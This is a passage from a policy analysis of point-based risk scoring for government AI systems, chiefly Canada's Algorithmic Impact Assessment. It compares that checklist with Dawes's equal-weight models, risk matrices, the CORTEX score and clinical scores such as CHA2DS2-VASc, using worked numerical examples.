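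An invented example shows how much the weights matter. An agency wants to predict what share of each benefit system's refusals an appeal body will overturn. It has three predictors, namely the age of the training data, the number of data sources, and the share of cases that no official looks at. They correlate with overturned refusals at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and with one another at 0.3. With equal weights, the total has a correlation of 0.9 / √(3 + 6 × 0.3) = 0.41. Other weights give these results:

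| Weights for data age, data sources and unchecked cases | Correlation with overturned refusals |
|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.19 and 0.04 (the best possible) | 0.44 |
| 3, 2 and 1 | 0.44 |
| 1, 1 and 1 | 0.41 |
| 1, 2 and 3 (the wrong order) | 0.35 |
| −1, 1 and 1 (the wrong direction for data age) | 0.06 |

The best weight for data age is more than seven times the best weight for unchecked cases, yet weighting them equally loses only 0.03. Even ranking the predictors in reverse order of importance leaves a usable score. But if the agency wrongly assumes that older training data are safer, the score becomes almost useless. Dawes and Corrigan could randomise the sizes of their weights because they had already set the directions correctly.

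Statisticians call this insensitivity a "flat maximum", because accuracy barely falls as the weights move away from the best ones. In 1975, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth derived the lowest correlation that an equally weighted total could have with the best-fitting total. This lower limit is fairly high in most practical situations. It rises when the predictors correlate more strongly with one another, because moving points from one item to a similar one hardly changes the total, and it falls as the number of predictors grows. In the three-predictor example, the equally weighted and best-fitting totals correlate at 0.92.

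Fitted weights also have to be estimated from data, and in a small sample some of the fit is luck that won't recur. In the Illinois grades study, which had 90 students and 10 predictors, the fitted model's correlation was 0.69 on the original students but 0.57 on new ones. According to Dawes, statisticians need 15 to 20 cases per predictor before fitted weights beat equal ones. The psychiatric study had about 78 patients per predictor, and its fitted weights predicted much better than equal ones. By Dawes's ratio, fitting weights for the AIA's 65 risk items would require roughly 1,000 to 1,300 assessed systems with known outcomes, far more than Canada has.

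The Treasury Board's whole-number weights are not a problem in themselves. *Psychological AI* (2023) describes a method called select-regress-and-round, which rounds the weights from a regression on the principle that losing some precision can improve prediction.

### Do AI checklists meet the conditions?

Dawes's result requires each item to be related to the outcome in a known direction, whatever the answers to the other items. Many AIA items seem to meet this condition. For example, a system with irreversible effects is more worrying than one with brief effects, other things being equal. Other items are less clear. The Employment Insurance model got 4 points for drawing on several data sources. Extra sources create more opportunities for privacy breaches and mismatched records, but they also let a system check one record against another, which may reduce wrong decisions. The direction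 of such an item depends on which harm the score should predict. Each of Dawes's data sets had a single outcome, whereas the AIA adds privacy, legal, financial and environmental matters into one total.

Equal weighting also works only if the predictors are on a common scale. Dawes calls it "nonsensical" to add raw test scores and grade averages, because the variable with the bigger numbers would dominate the other. An item's influence on a checklist's ranking depends on how much the answers vary as well as on its weight, even though the points appear to share one scale. Suppose 95% of federal systems use personal information and get 4 points for it. The standard deviation of those points is 4 × √(0.95 × 0.05), or about 0.87. An item worth only 2 points that splits the systems in half has a standard deviation of 1, so it separates systems more. The Secretariat could calculate each item's actual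 influence from the published assessments.

The items also need consistent measurement. In the admissions studies, the inputs included test scores and grades, which are the same whoever records them. Some AIA items are like this, such as the security class of the data, but teams must also judge a system's effect on rights and dignity. The Hodgkin's doctors' codings were useful even though they required difficult judgments, so subjective items can be useful. But the doctors had no stake in the scores, whereas an AIA team has less work to do if its system scores low.

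The last condition is a criterion to check the predictions against. Dawes thought his method could help even without one. His example was a graduate school that wants to admit the students who will have the best long-term careers, which nobody can measure for at least 20 years. The school still knows that test scores, past grades and good references probably help predict those careers, so it can add them up. This argument is reasonable, and the Treasury Board could use it, but it extrapolates from cases in which researchers did have a criterion and could see that the sum predicted it.

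The closest precedent for an AI checklist may be a choice of police bullets, an example Dawes takes from Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point ammunition, and opponents said it was too cruel. Hammond and Adelman had policymakers name the dimensions that mattered, which were stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those dimensions. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. The bullet with the best total stopped people better and injured them less than the one then in use, and the city council accepted it.

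The Denver method settled the dispute sensibly even though it had no outcome data to validate it. It did so by having one group decide what mattered and a separate group rate the options, with no one rating their own product. Canadian officials also choose the AIA's items and weights, but the team behind the system supplies the ratings. The Denver researchers also had an easier task, because they had to pick only one bullet, whereas an AI checklist has to classify every system. All but eight of the bullets were plainly worse than some other bullet, so any set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

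In 1978, William Remus and Lynn Jenicke objected to Dawes's use of correlation because it ignores the costs of misclassifying people. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative. A university with 20 places, for example, wants the best 20 applicants, so it only needs a good ranking. This defence doesn't cover the AIA, which classifies each system separately against fixed cut-offs, with no limit on how many can be placed in Level III.

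Two sets of weights whose totals correlate at 0.92 rank systems in nearly the same order, but they can still classify a system differently, as the invented example shows. If both totals follow a bell curve and the cut-off is in the middle, about one system in eight falls on different sides of it depending on the weights. If the totals correlate at 0.80, it is one in five. The choice of weights therefore matters less when the score ranks systems for review than when it decides whether software may refuse a claim without an official involved.

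### Objections to the formulas

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection. A formula might predict from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema on a given night. An observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Formulas leave out broken legs because such injuries are rare, but in this case the injury outweighs every other factor.

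Experts are right to override a formula in a case like the broken leg, but they tend to see such exceptions where there are none. If their exceptions were usually justified, they would predict better than consistent models of their own judgments, and generally they don't. Dawes also describes a hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made "obvious errors". The evidence suggests that the clinicians made more errors, but theirs were harder to notice.

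"Broken legs", the unusual facts that a formula omits but that should override its prediction, may be more common among AI systems than among job applicants. Kuncel and colleagues argue that the dimensions of job performance have been stable for decades, and that a formula still works when its weights change, as long as no predictor reverses direction. AI has changed much faster. For instance, an item that penalises using an outside general-purpose model could become meaningless or even reverse direction as such models improve. A sensible process would let reviewers raise or lower a system's tier for a stated reason, and would record each change. Dawes recommended that clinicians keep similar records of their own predictions, so that they could not remember only their successes.

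Another criticism is that studies exaggerate a formula's accuracy when they test it on the same people used to fit it, and that some report only the predictors that worked. Kuncel and colleagues dealt with both problems by shrinking the fitted correlations and excluding formulas whose builders had selected predictors after seeing the results. They also excluded comparisons in which the formula had information that the expert lacked. Small samples remain a weakness. In one of the studies they included, with 38 students, faculty ratings correlated with later success at 0.74 and the formula at 0.54. At Oregon, the widely quoted figure of 0.19 for the admissions committee comes from 23 students.

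The Oregon comparison was probably also unfair to the committee. The data include only admitted students, whom the committee had admitted because it rated them highly, so its ratings of them varied little. This would lower the ratings' correlation with later performance more than it lowered the test scores' correlation. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, still emphasize the Oregon case, where single variables from the files predicted better than the committee. Equal weights also beat the judges in the other four data sets, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on Oregon.

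Few individual experts beat the formulas, which is how Dawes answers critics who say the researchers must have picked the wrong experts. Of the 29 clinical psychologists, only 5 beat the equally weighted formula and none beat the fitted one. In the Illinois study, no judge beat an equally weighted formula.

When a university dean was told that an admissions formula correlated with later success at 0.4 and the committee's judgments at 0.2, he wrote, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that much of what happens to a person is chance and that a modest forecast is better than a worse one. He was right about admissions, where the school has to pick somebody. The dean's objection is stronger for a tool that sorts AI systems into risk tiers. If a government wanted the more harmful half of its AI systems in the upper tier, and both scores and harms followed a bell curve, a score that correlated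 with harm at 0.4 would put about 37% of systems in the wrong tier, compared with 44% for a correlation of 0.2 and 50% for a coin toss.

Critics less often point out that these studies compare ways of combining the same information, a limit that matters more for AI. A peer reviewer of an AI system can gather new information by running the software, reading the code or interviewing the staff who use it. The research supports adding up the answers on a form instead of combining them by judgment, but it doesn't show that a form can replace an investigation.

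### When people do as well as the formula

One experiment seemed to contradict the pattern. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared people recruited online with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Each of the 400 participants read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions listed five facts, including age, current charge and earlier offences. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

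Dressel and Farid also found that a linear formula with two features did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137. This fits Dawes's results and suggests that adding questions to a checklist does not necessarily make it more accurate.

The finding about the volunteers was harder to reconcile with earlier research, and several researchers published replies. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, some of whom worked for the administrative office of the US federal courts, disputed what the study implied about COMPAS and statistical tools in general. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants, changing its conditions one at a time. They suspected that the original design had helped the volunteers because they saw only the most useful facts and learned after every guess whether they were right.

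Under the original conditions, people and COMPAS were again about equally accurate, at 64% and 65%. COMPAS did better when the task was more realistic. For violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants went on to commit, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, compared with 83% for people who got feedback and 60% for people who didn't. Those without feedback kept overestimating the danger, even though the instructions told them how rare rearrest was.

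The 89% is less impressive than it looks, since predicting that nobody would reoffend would also be right 89% of the time. Lin and colleagues therefore compared rankings as well. For another group of people, 9% of whom returned to prison, participants saw ten additional risk factors, such as employment and drug use, but did not make use of them. The half they rated riskiest contained 58% of those who later went back, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. An existing point-based instrument captured 74% in its riskiest half, and the researchers' own statistical model, which did use the additional factors, captured 80%.

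An official who assesses AI systems works in much the same conditions as the participants who did worst. Serious failures are probably uncommon, an assessor rarely hears what happened to a system after launch, and the AIA has 65 risk items to weigh. These conditions are a good reason not to replace the checklist with unaided judgment. However, the statistical model for the COMPAS data was trained on 6,214 past cases with known outcomes, and no government has a comparable set of cases for AI.

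Lin and colleagues suggest that courts ask judges to write down their risk estimates and later tell them what the defendants did. Departments could do the same for AI reviewers by sending them the complaints, appeals and overturned decisions for each system a year after launch. In the experiments, this kind of feedback corrected people's tendency to overestimate risk, but the researchers doubted that it would improve how well people ranked cases by risk as much.

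## Does adding points make sense when the quantity is risk?

The studies that favour formulas mostly predict a single outcome, such as a student's grades, from facts that each raise or lower it. Risk, by contrast, is the product of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how many people it would reach. A checklist that adds these factors can rank AI systems in the wrong order even when every answer is correct.

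### What a total assumes

Adding points lets a low score on one item offset a high score on another, which decision researchers call compensation. By choosing the AIA's points, officials therefore decide how much each kind of risk counts relative to the others.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada completed an AIA that shows some of those rates. It used version 0.10.0 of the form, which has a maximum of 126 points, to assess two tools that sort work-permit applications from people already in Canada. The tools can approve an applicant's eligibility but cannot refuse it, and an officer makes every final decision. The department answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high, which added 4 points. It also got 4 points for each of three other answers: the tools connect to other IT systems, they draw on several data sources, and one part of the department built them while another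 uses them. The total was 52 points, or 41%, which is Level II. Without the points for very high stakes, it would have been 48 points, or 38%, which is still Level II.

PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, from Canada's procurement and payroll department, covers an AI assistant that helps staff work through a backlog of pay problems. The department answered that the stakes were not very high, but the assistant's raw score was 54, two points more than the work-permit tools. The department rated the effect on health and well-being as "moderate" because it expected the assistant to relieve its employees' stress. That answer added 2 risk points, against 1 for "little to no impact", so an expected benefit raised the risk score by one point.

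Adding points also assumes that each item adds the same amount of risk whatever the other answers are. Suppose a checklist adds 3 points for a model that nobody can explain. It adds the same 3 points whether the model sorts mail or refuses asylum claims, although the lack of an explanation matters far more to an asylum seeker.

### Where a sum and a product disagree

For one kind of harm, the expected amount in a year is

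expected harm = number of cases × chance of harm in each case × severity of the harm

In an invented example, an assessor scores two systems by rating each factor from 1 to 5 and adding up the ratings. One system sorts messages that citizens send to a ministry, and the other recommends which disability payments to stop.

| | Message sorter | Disability payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 1,000,000 (5 points) | 50,000 (3 points) |
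| Share of cases it gets wrong | 10% (5 points) | 2% (3 points) |
| Loss to the person for each error | $1 (1 point) | $2,000 (4 points) |
| Points added | 11 | 10 |
| Points multiplied | 25 | 36 |
| Expected loss a year | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |

Adding the ratings ranks the message sorter as the riskier system, although the payment tool causes 20 times as much loss. Multiplying them gives the right order but understates the gap, because the payment tool's score of 36 is less than one and a half times the message sorter's 25.

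Adding would work if the points were logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If each point stood for a tenfold difference, the sum would rank systems exactly as the product does. On that scale the message sorter scores 6 for its cases, −1 for its error rate and 0 for its losses, a total of 5. The payment tool scores 4.7 − 1.7 + 3.3 = 6.3. Designers who want to keep a simple sum could therefore use rating bands that rise by the same constant factor on every item. This would still fail for a harm that cannot happen, because its expected value is zero however severe it would be, and no finite number of points can represent zero.

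Most systems can cause several kinds of harm, such as lost income and leaked medical records. The total expected harm is found by multiplying the factors within each kind, then adding the results across kinds. The AIA adds at both stages and omits some of the factors. In its spring 2025 wording, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asks what proportion of clients the system will be applied to, but never how many people that is. A tool for all 200 clients of a small programme falls in the highest band, while one for 10% of five million pensioners, or 500,000 people, falls in the lowest. Another question covers how badly people would be affected if the system wrongly included or overlooked them, but not how often this happens.

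Expected harm isn't the only reasonable definition of risk. A government may want an official to decide asylum claims no matter how rarely software makes mistakes, because it thinks refugees have a right to a human decision. But that reasoning doesn't support adding points either, since no number of reassuring answers to other questions should cancel a right.

### What Canada's weights imply

The maximum scores that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published in May 2026 limit how much each risk area can add to a system's score. The impact area is worth up to 52 points and the decision area up to 8, so full marks on both give 60 points. The data area is worth up to 55 of the 169 points available, so a system with no data points can score at most 114.

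| Hypothetical system | Points out of 169 | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks on impact and decision, nothing elsewhere | 60 | 36% | II |
| Full marks on data, nothing elsewhere | 55 | 33% | II |
| Full marks on everything except data | 114 | 67% | III |

A system therefore needs at least 15 data points to reach Level IV, which starts at 129, whatever it does to people.

These figures are bounds, and no real system would match them exactly. Some of the mildest answers carry points. In the Employment Insurance assessment, three such answers, about who controls and collects the data, carried 1 point each. If those points still apply, every system scores at least 3 on data, and the bounds rise from 60 to 63 and from 114 to 117. Neither increase changes the level.

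The 60-point bound is also too generous. The decision question lists eight categories, including licences, social assistance and law enforcement, and teams tick all that apply. In both the Employment Insurance and the work-permit assessments, one ticked category earned 1 point. The area's maximum is now 8, so each category probably still counts for 1. If so, software for investigating crimes and software for issuing commercial fishing licences each get 1 point, and only a system that did everything on the list could get 8. A system that made one kind of decision and got the maximum score on impact would have 53 points, or 31%.

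However, a system that could ruin people's lives would usually score in other areas too, because it would use their personal information and probably attract public scrutiny. A real assessment is a better test of how much severity counts. The Employment Insurance model scored 30 out of 126, with the mildest answer on all seven ratings of how severe and lasting its effects would be. Version 0.10.0 seems to score these ratings from 1 to 4. The published middle answers earn 2 points, and a top mark of 4 fits the 42-point maximum that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gave for the impact area.

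Changing all seven ratings to the worst answer would add 21 points. The model would then have irreversible, permanent and very severe effects on everything the form covers, but it would score only 51 points, or 40%. That is Level II, where software may decide without an official. A consistent team would also rate the stakes as very high (4 points) and the clients as particularly vulnerable (3 points), bringing the score to 58 points, or 46%, which is still Level II. Changing only the health rating from "little to no impact" to "very high impact" would add 3 points, one fewer than the model got for connecting to other IT systems.

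Safeguards can also compensate for risk, because the 15% deduction applies whichever risks they address. A system whose main danger is wrong refusals can get the deduction for audit trails and privacy measures. The pay assistant had 38 mitigation points, just above the 37 it needed, so its score fell from 54 to 46. On the current form, a system with the deduction needs about 152 of 169 raw points to stay in Level IV.

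### Overlapping questions and numbered words

Some items award points for the same fact. Three questions about personal information and its security class gave the Employment Insurance model 7 points, and most software that decides on benefits would score on all three. Another 8 points came from drawing on several sources and connecting to other IT systems, which also tend to go together. These two groups of questions account for half of the model's 30 points.

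The effect on rankings is easy to calculate. If two items each have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of r, their sum has a standard deviation of

s × √(2 + 2r)

If the points from two items each have standard deviation s, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41s when the items are unrelated and 2s when they always get the same answer. A duplicated item therefore has about 41% more influence on the ranking than two unrelated items with the same weights.

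Overlap between questions is sometimes useful. Examiners ask several questions on one topic because each answer depends partly on luck, and a checklist could do the same for something that is hard to judge, such as the effect on dignity. But whether a system uses personal information is a documented fact, so asking about it repeatedly doesn't make the score more accurate. The Secretariat could look for items that nearly always occur together in the published assessments and cap the points for each group.

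Adding points is also a problem when the answers are "little", "moderate", "high" and "very high", because these form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances. Scoring them 1, 2, 3 and 4 assumes that the step from "little" to "moderate" is as big as the step from "high" to "very high". Suppose one system rates "moderate" on five kinds of harm and another rates "very high" on one and "little" on the other four. The first scores 10 and the second 8. If the four answers were worth 1, 2, 5 and 15 points, the first would still score 10 but the second would score 19. Both scales keep the answers in the right order, so the words alone don't determine which system belongs in the higher tier.

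Multiplying ordinal ratings has the same weakness. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher of professional information, compares it to claiming that 70 degrees is twice as hot as 35. It found this mistake in safety guidance from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, whose scores would make a "remote" chance of a "hazardous" event twice as risky as an "improbable" chance of a "major" one.

### Risk matrices have faults too

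A risk matrix, like the one in Australia's federal assessment, avoids adding unrelated points. Many people assume that the colours of its cells reflect the underlying amounts of risk. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why they often don't, drawing on a 2008 paper by the American risk analyst Tony Cox, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*

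Cox defined risk as likelihood times severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and asked what colours a grid could have if it followed three modest rules. Every hazard in a red cell must be riskier than every hazard in a green one. A small change in a hazard must not move it straight from green to red. Cells that contain about the same amounts of risk should have the same colour.

The first rule excludes red from the lowest-likelihood column, because each of its cells contains hazards whose likelihood, and therefore risk, is close to zero. The same goes for the lowest-severity row. Cox proved that the three rules together require this column and row to be entirely green, which leaves only one possible colouring for a three-by-three grid. That colouring still puts some hazards in the wrong order. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.32 and a severity of 0.95 has a risk of 0.30 and is green, while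 one with 0.35 on both scales has a risk of 0.12 and is yellow.

Risk matrices do worst when the most severe harms are also the rarest. Suppose that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, and a two-by-two grid splits each scale at 0.5. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.40 is rated low, and its risk (likelihood times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.15 and a severity of 0.60 is rated medium, but its risk is only 0.09. Every hazard rated medium in this example is less risky than every hazard rated low, so an official would do better choosing between them at random. AI systems may often fit this pattern, since minor errors are common and disasters are rare.

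Real matrices have this problem too. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of a US military standard's matrix that ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who defends matrices, accepts Cox's finding that they can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He values them because they bring some consistency to priorities and keep group discussions focused, but he warns that biased or inexperienced users can produce misleading ratings.

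Much of Cox's criticism applies to any method that turns a continuous quantity into a few classes, including checklists. On the current AIA, for example, systems with 44 and 84 points are both Level II. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) reports that the consultant Douglas Hubbard criticised weighted scores and matrices together, and noted that many official standards endorse both. Replacing a checklist with a matrix would force assessors to think about likelihood, but it would not give them the data to estimate it.

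### The case for adding anyway

A total is easy to check because a published AIA shows the points for each answer. A claimant's lawyer can add them up, see which answers mattered and challenge the doubtful ones. All the criticisms above of the Employment Insurance score depend on the points being public. A formula with exponents or simulations would be harder to question, both for the public and for many of the officials who have to apply it.

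Sums also hold up well when nobody knows the right weights, as Dawes showed for predictions of a single outcome. This is partly true even when risk is the product of the ratings. If every combination of three ratings from 1 to 5 is equally common, the sum of the ratings has a correlation of 0.90 with their product. The two differ mostly when one rating is very different from the others. A sum is therefore a reasonable way to rank a large group of ordinary systems, but it is poor at catching an unusual system with a single terrible feature.

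A single wrong answer also has a limited effect on a sum. In the assessments of the Employment Insurance model and the work-permit tools, no answer is worth more than 4 risk points, so one mistake moves the total by at most about 3 percentage points. The alternatives to adding are more sensitive to single answers, so they catch extreme cases better but also raise more false alarms.

### Four ways to limit compensation

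| Rule | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the ratings | Severity counts for more when harm is likely or widespread | One rating that is too low shrinks the whole score |
| CORTEX, a weighted sum with a product inside it | Uses incident records and shows uncertainty | Compensation returns through the sum |
| Highest item sets the tier | Low ratings cannot hide a high one | More false alarms with every added item, and no difference between one problem and several |
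| Override questions on top of a total | Catches named dangers and keeps the total for the rest | Misses dangers that nobody listed |

Multiplying ratings best matches how expected harm is calculated, but it needs a believable estimate for every factor. Suppose a system deserves a 3 on each of three items and the assessor gives it a 2 on each. The sum falls by a third, from 9 to 6, while the product falls by 70%, from 27 to 8. Likelihood is usually the hardest factor to estimate for a new AI system, and an error in it changes the product proportionally. Multiplying also produces ties that officials may not want, since a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) scores the same as a constant nuisance (5 × 1).

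Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, proposed a more elaborate score for 29 groups of AI failures, such as leaks of personal data and discriminatory outcomes. They rated likelihood by how often each group appears among more than 1,200 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. They then multiplied it by an impact rating and passed the product through a curve to get a value U between 0 and 1. The final score is a weighted sum:

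score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

C stands for the sensitivity of the context, G for the level of regulatory oversight, T for technical exposure, E for the setting where the system runs, and R for the risk that remains after safeguards.

Because the terms are added, high values on some can once again offset low values on others. For a general-purpose chatbot, the last five terms add up to 0.438, so a failure with a likelihood of 0 still scores 0.438, while the worst failure on the list scores only 0.770. With the suggested values for facial recognition in public places, the same five terms add up to 0.595. A facial recognition failure with a likelihood of 0 therefore gets the same score as a chatbot failure with a likelihood of 1 and the maximum impact of 5.

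The curve weakens the score further. Muhammad and colleagues wanted it to amplify the most serious combinations of likelihood and impact, but it flattens at the top. Raising their product from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041.

The high floor does have the advantage of giving groups with a likelihood of 0 a score above zero, which a pure product would not. In CORTEX, a likelihood of 0 doesn't mean that a failure is impossible, because the two groups with that rating have two and three recorded incidents.

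CORTEX also reruns each score 10,000 times with slightly different inputs and reports the spread. This shows an official how much the score depends on uncertain ratings, but a stable score can still be only weakly related to harm.

The AI Inherent Risk Scale (AIIRS) avoids compensation by classifying a task by its worst feature, so one high rating makes the task high-risk. According to the OECD's *AI Inherent Risk Scale (AIIRS)*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI tools, an assessor rates a task done with generative AI on how much it depends on the AI being right, how easily a person can check the output, and how serious an error would be. The scale does not cover autonomous AI agents, or the accuracy and privacy of the AI system itself, so it could not replace the AIA.

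The weakness of a highest-item rule grows with the length of the checklist. If assessors wrongly give a harmless system a high rating on 5% of items, independently of one another, then the chance of at least one false alarm with k items is

1 − 0.95^k

That is 14% for three items, 64% for 20 and 96% for the AIA's 65. A rule that works for a three-question scale would put nearly every federal system in the top tier, and reviewers could no longer tell which ones most needed review. The rule also gives a system with one medium-rated problem the same class as a system with ten.

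An override question limits this drawback because only a few answers can set a minimum tier. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat came close to adding one in its fall 2024 draft of the form, which asked whether a system would pose "undue risks" to clients and kept the older question about very high stakes. Both questions are missing from the spring 2025 wording. The draft doesn't specify how many points they would have carried or whether a "yes" would have raised the level automatically.

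Suppose an override placed any system with a "very high" rating for rights, dignity, health, finances or the environment at Level III or above. The Employment Insurance model, as the department described it, would stay at Level I. The version with the worst possible effects would move from Level II to Level III, where an official would have to make the final decision. With the same 5% error rate, however, the five ratings would wrongly raise about 23% of harmless systems, so a government would want clear definitions of "very high" and a reviewer to confirm each case.

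Neither Muhammad and colleagues nor the AIIRS entry compares ratings with later harm, and the catalogue lists no examples of anyone using the scale. The arithmetic is still a reason to add a few overrides to the AIA's total rather than replace it, because they correct its worst errors and leave most systems' scores unchanged. How many false alarms the overrides would cause depends on how reliably officials recognise a very severe effect.

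## How have point scores fared in medicine?

Doctors have used point scores for decades. The best ones avoid the ranking errors that come from adding unrelated points, because researchers derive the points from the outcomes of thousands of patients and each point stands for the same proportional increase in risk. Other medical scores did badly when researchers tested them, and some of those look more like the AIA.

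### How a clinical score gets its points

The standard method for building medical point scores comes from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948 to learn who develops heart disease. Sullivan, Massaro and D'Agostino (2004) explained how to turn the study's statistical models into a points system that doctors and patients can use without a calculator.

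Researchers record people's risk factors, such as age, blood pressure and smoking, and wait to see who falls ill. *General cardiovascular risk profile for use in primary care* (2008) followed 8,491 people with an average age of 49. Researchers then fit a Cox regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the rate at which people fall ill.

*A method to construct a points system to predict cardiovascular disease* sets out how to turn that model into points. The researchers divide each factor into categories and choose a reference value for each category, usually its midpoint, so people aged 40 to 49 count as 44.5. One category of each factor is the baseline and gets 0 points. The others get

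points = coefficient × (reference value − baseline value) / B

rounded to a whole number. B is the amount of risk that one point stands for.

*Patient-oriented risk score for predicting death 1 year after myocardial infarction* converts the coefficients of a statistical model into points for a patient's risk of dying in the year after a heart attack. The coefficient for age was 0.078 per year, and the researchers made one point equal to five years of ageing, so the value of one point, B, was 0.078 × 5 = 0.39. A patient aged 78 belongs to a group with a midpoint of 77, which is 20 years above the youngest group's midpoint of 57, and gets 0.078 × 20 / 0.39 = 4 points. Diabetes had a coefficient of 0.515, which gives 0.515 / 0.39 = 1.32 and rounds to 1 point.

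These coefficients are logarithms, so each point multiplies the death rate by about 1.48, whether it comes from age or diabetes, and 4 points multiply it by about 4.8. An AIA point does not correspond to a fixed change in risk.

Rounding to whole-number points loses some information. Diabetes raised the death rate by 67%, but its single point represents an increase of only 48%. The overall loss is usually small. In *Development and temporal validation of a clinical prediction score*, which covers blood clots after hip-fracture surgery, using whole-number points lowered the AUC from 0.83 to 0.81.

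### How the scores do on new patients

The best way to test a score is to try it on patients whose data its makers did not use to build it. Researchers have done this many times with CHA2DS2-VASc, which estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Blood thinners prevent many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding, so doctors try to prescribe them only to patients whose stroke risk is high enough.

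In *Refining Clinical Risk Stratification for Predicting Stroke and Thromboembolism in Atrial Fibrillation* (2010), Lip, Nieuwlaat and colleagues reworked an existing British list of risk factors into the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score and checked it against a survey of European patients. The score gives 2 points each for a previous stroke and for being 75 or older, and 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, being 65 to 74 and being female. Its simple weights make it more like the AIA than the Framingham scores are.

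Unlike an AIA level, each CHA2DS2-VASc total has an observed rate of strokes and other clots. *A New Risk Scheme to Predict Ischemic Stroke and Other Thromboembolism* reports the rate at each score in a cohort called ATRIA, measured per patient-year (one patient followed for one year).

| Score | Strokes and other clots | Patient-years | Rate per 100 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,493 | 0.04 |
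| 1 | 21 | 3,806 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 46 | 5,560 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 121 | 7,305 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 193 | 6,898 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 175 | 4,057 | 4.31 |
| 6 | 85 | 1,783 | 4.77 |
| 7 | 24 | 498 | 4.82 |
| 8 | 14 | 179 | 7.82 |
| 9 | 5 | 30 | 16.62 |

The rate rises at every step, although the rate in the last row is based on only five events. The C-index, a version of the AUC for patients followed over time, was 0.70.

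The stroke rates for each score do not carry over well to other patients. In *Comparison of Clinical Outcomes Among Patients With Atrial Fibrillation or Atrial Flutter*, patients with atrial fibrillation and a score of 2 had a stroke rate of 2.30, nearly three times the ATRIA rate, even though the study did not count clots elsewhere in the body. Patients with atrial flutter, a related condition, reached the same rate only at a score of 4. A doctor who prescribes blood thinners whenever the yearly risk is above 1% would give them to a fibrillation patient with 2 points based on this study's rate, but not based on ATRIA's. Wicke, Schaller and colleagues (2019), in *Ischemic stroke risk estimation in patients without oral anticoagulation*, measured the rates again for southern Germany because stroke risk differs between regions and treatment settings.

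Researchers also continue to test whether each item belongs in a score. Two studies compared CHA2DS2-VASc with CHA2DS2-VA, which drops the point for being female. *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification* used Finnish records and found marginal differences between the two, and scores of this type generally had C-indices of about 0.65. *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme* found similar C-indices for both versions, between 0.62 and 0.71 depending on the year, but the shorter version sorted patients somewhat less well in later years.

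A newer score is meant to improve on both by giving the risk factors more precise weights. *Development and validation of the GLORIA-AF Stroke Weighted Risk Score* tested it on 8,309 patients from other studies. Its C-index was 0.652, compared with 0.616 for CHA2DS2-VA and 0.612 for CHA2DS2-VASc. This modest gain fits the earlier research on how little exact weights matter. The new score was also well calibrated, predicting about 149 strokes when 147 patients had one. But the study excluded 47% of the available patients because of missing data.

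Scores for heart disease have a similar record. American doctors' Pooled Cohort Equations came from four studies with more than 24,000 participants, where they had C-indices of 0.71 to 0.82. *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease* reports that the equations considerably overestimate risk in modern populations and are poorly calibrated outside the United States. In *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues (2019) noted growing evidence that such models often need adjusting to local patients.

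*United States Pooled Cohort Cardiovascular Disease Risk Scores in Adults With Diabetes* found that a Framingham score did even worse on 1,781 people with diabetes. A score's calibration slope is 1 when the predicted differences between patients match the observed ones. The Framingham score's slope was 0.56 for coronary heart disease, where it exaggerated the differences, and 2.96 for heart failure, where it greatly understated them.

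Doctors can deal with these problems by measuring how often the outcome occurs locally, then adjusting the predictions or the treatment threshold. Canada uses the same cut-offs for immigration, benefits and payroll systems, and without observed outcome rates it can't tell whether a score of 50% represents the same risk in each.

### Suicide-risk scales

Emergency departments have also used point scores to predict which patients will harm themselves again. The SAD PERSONS scale has ten items, such as sex, age, depression and lack of social support, each worth 1 point. A total of 0 to 4 means low risk, 5 or 6 moderate risk and 7 to 10 high risk.

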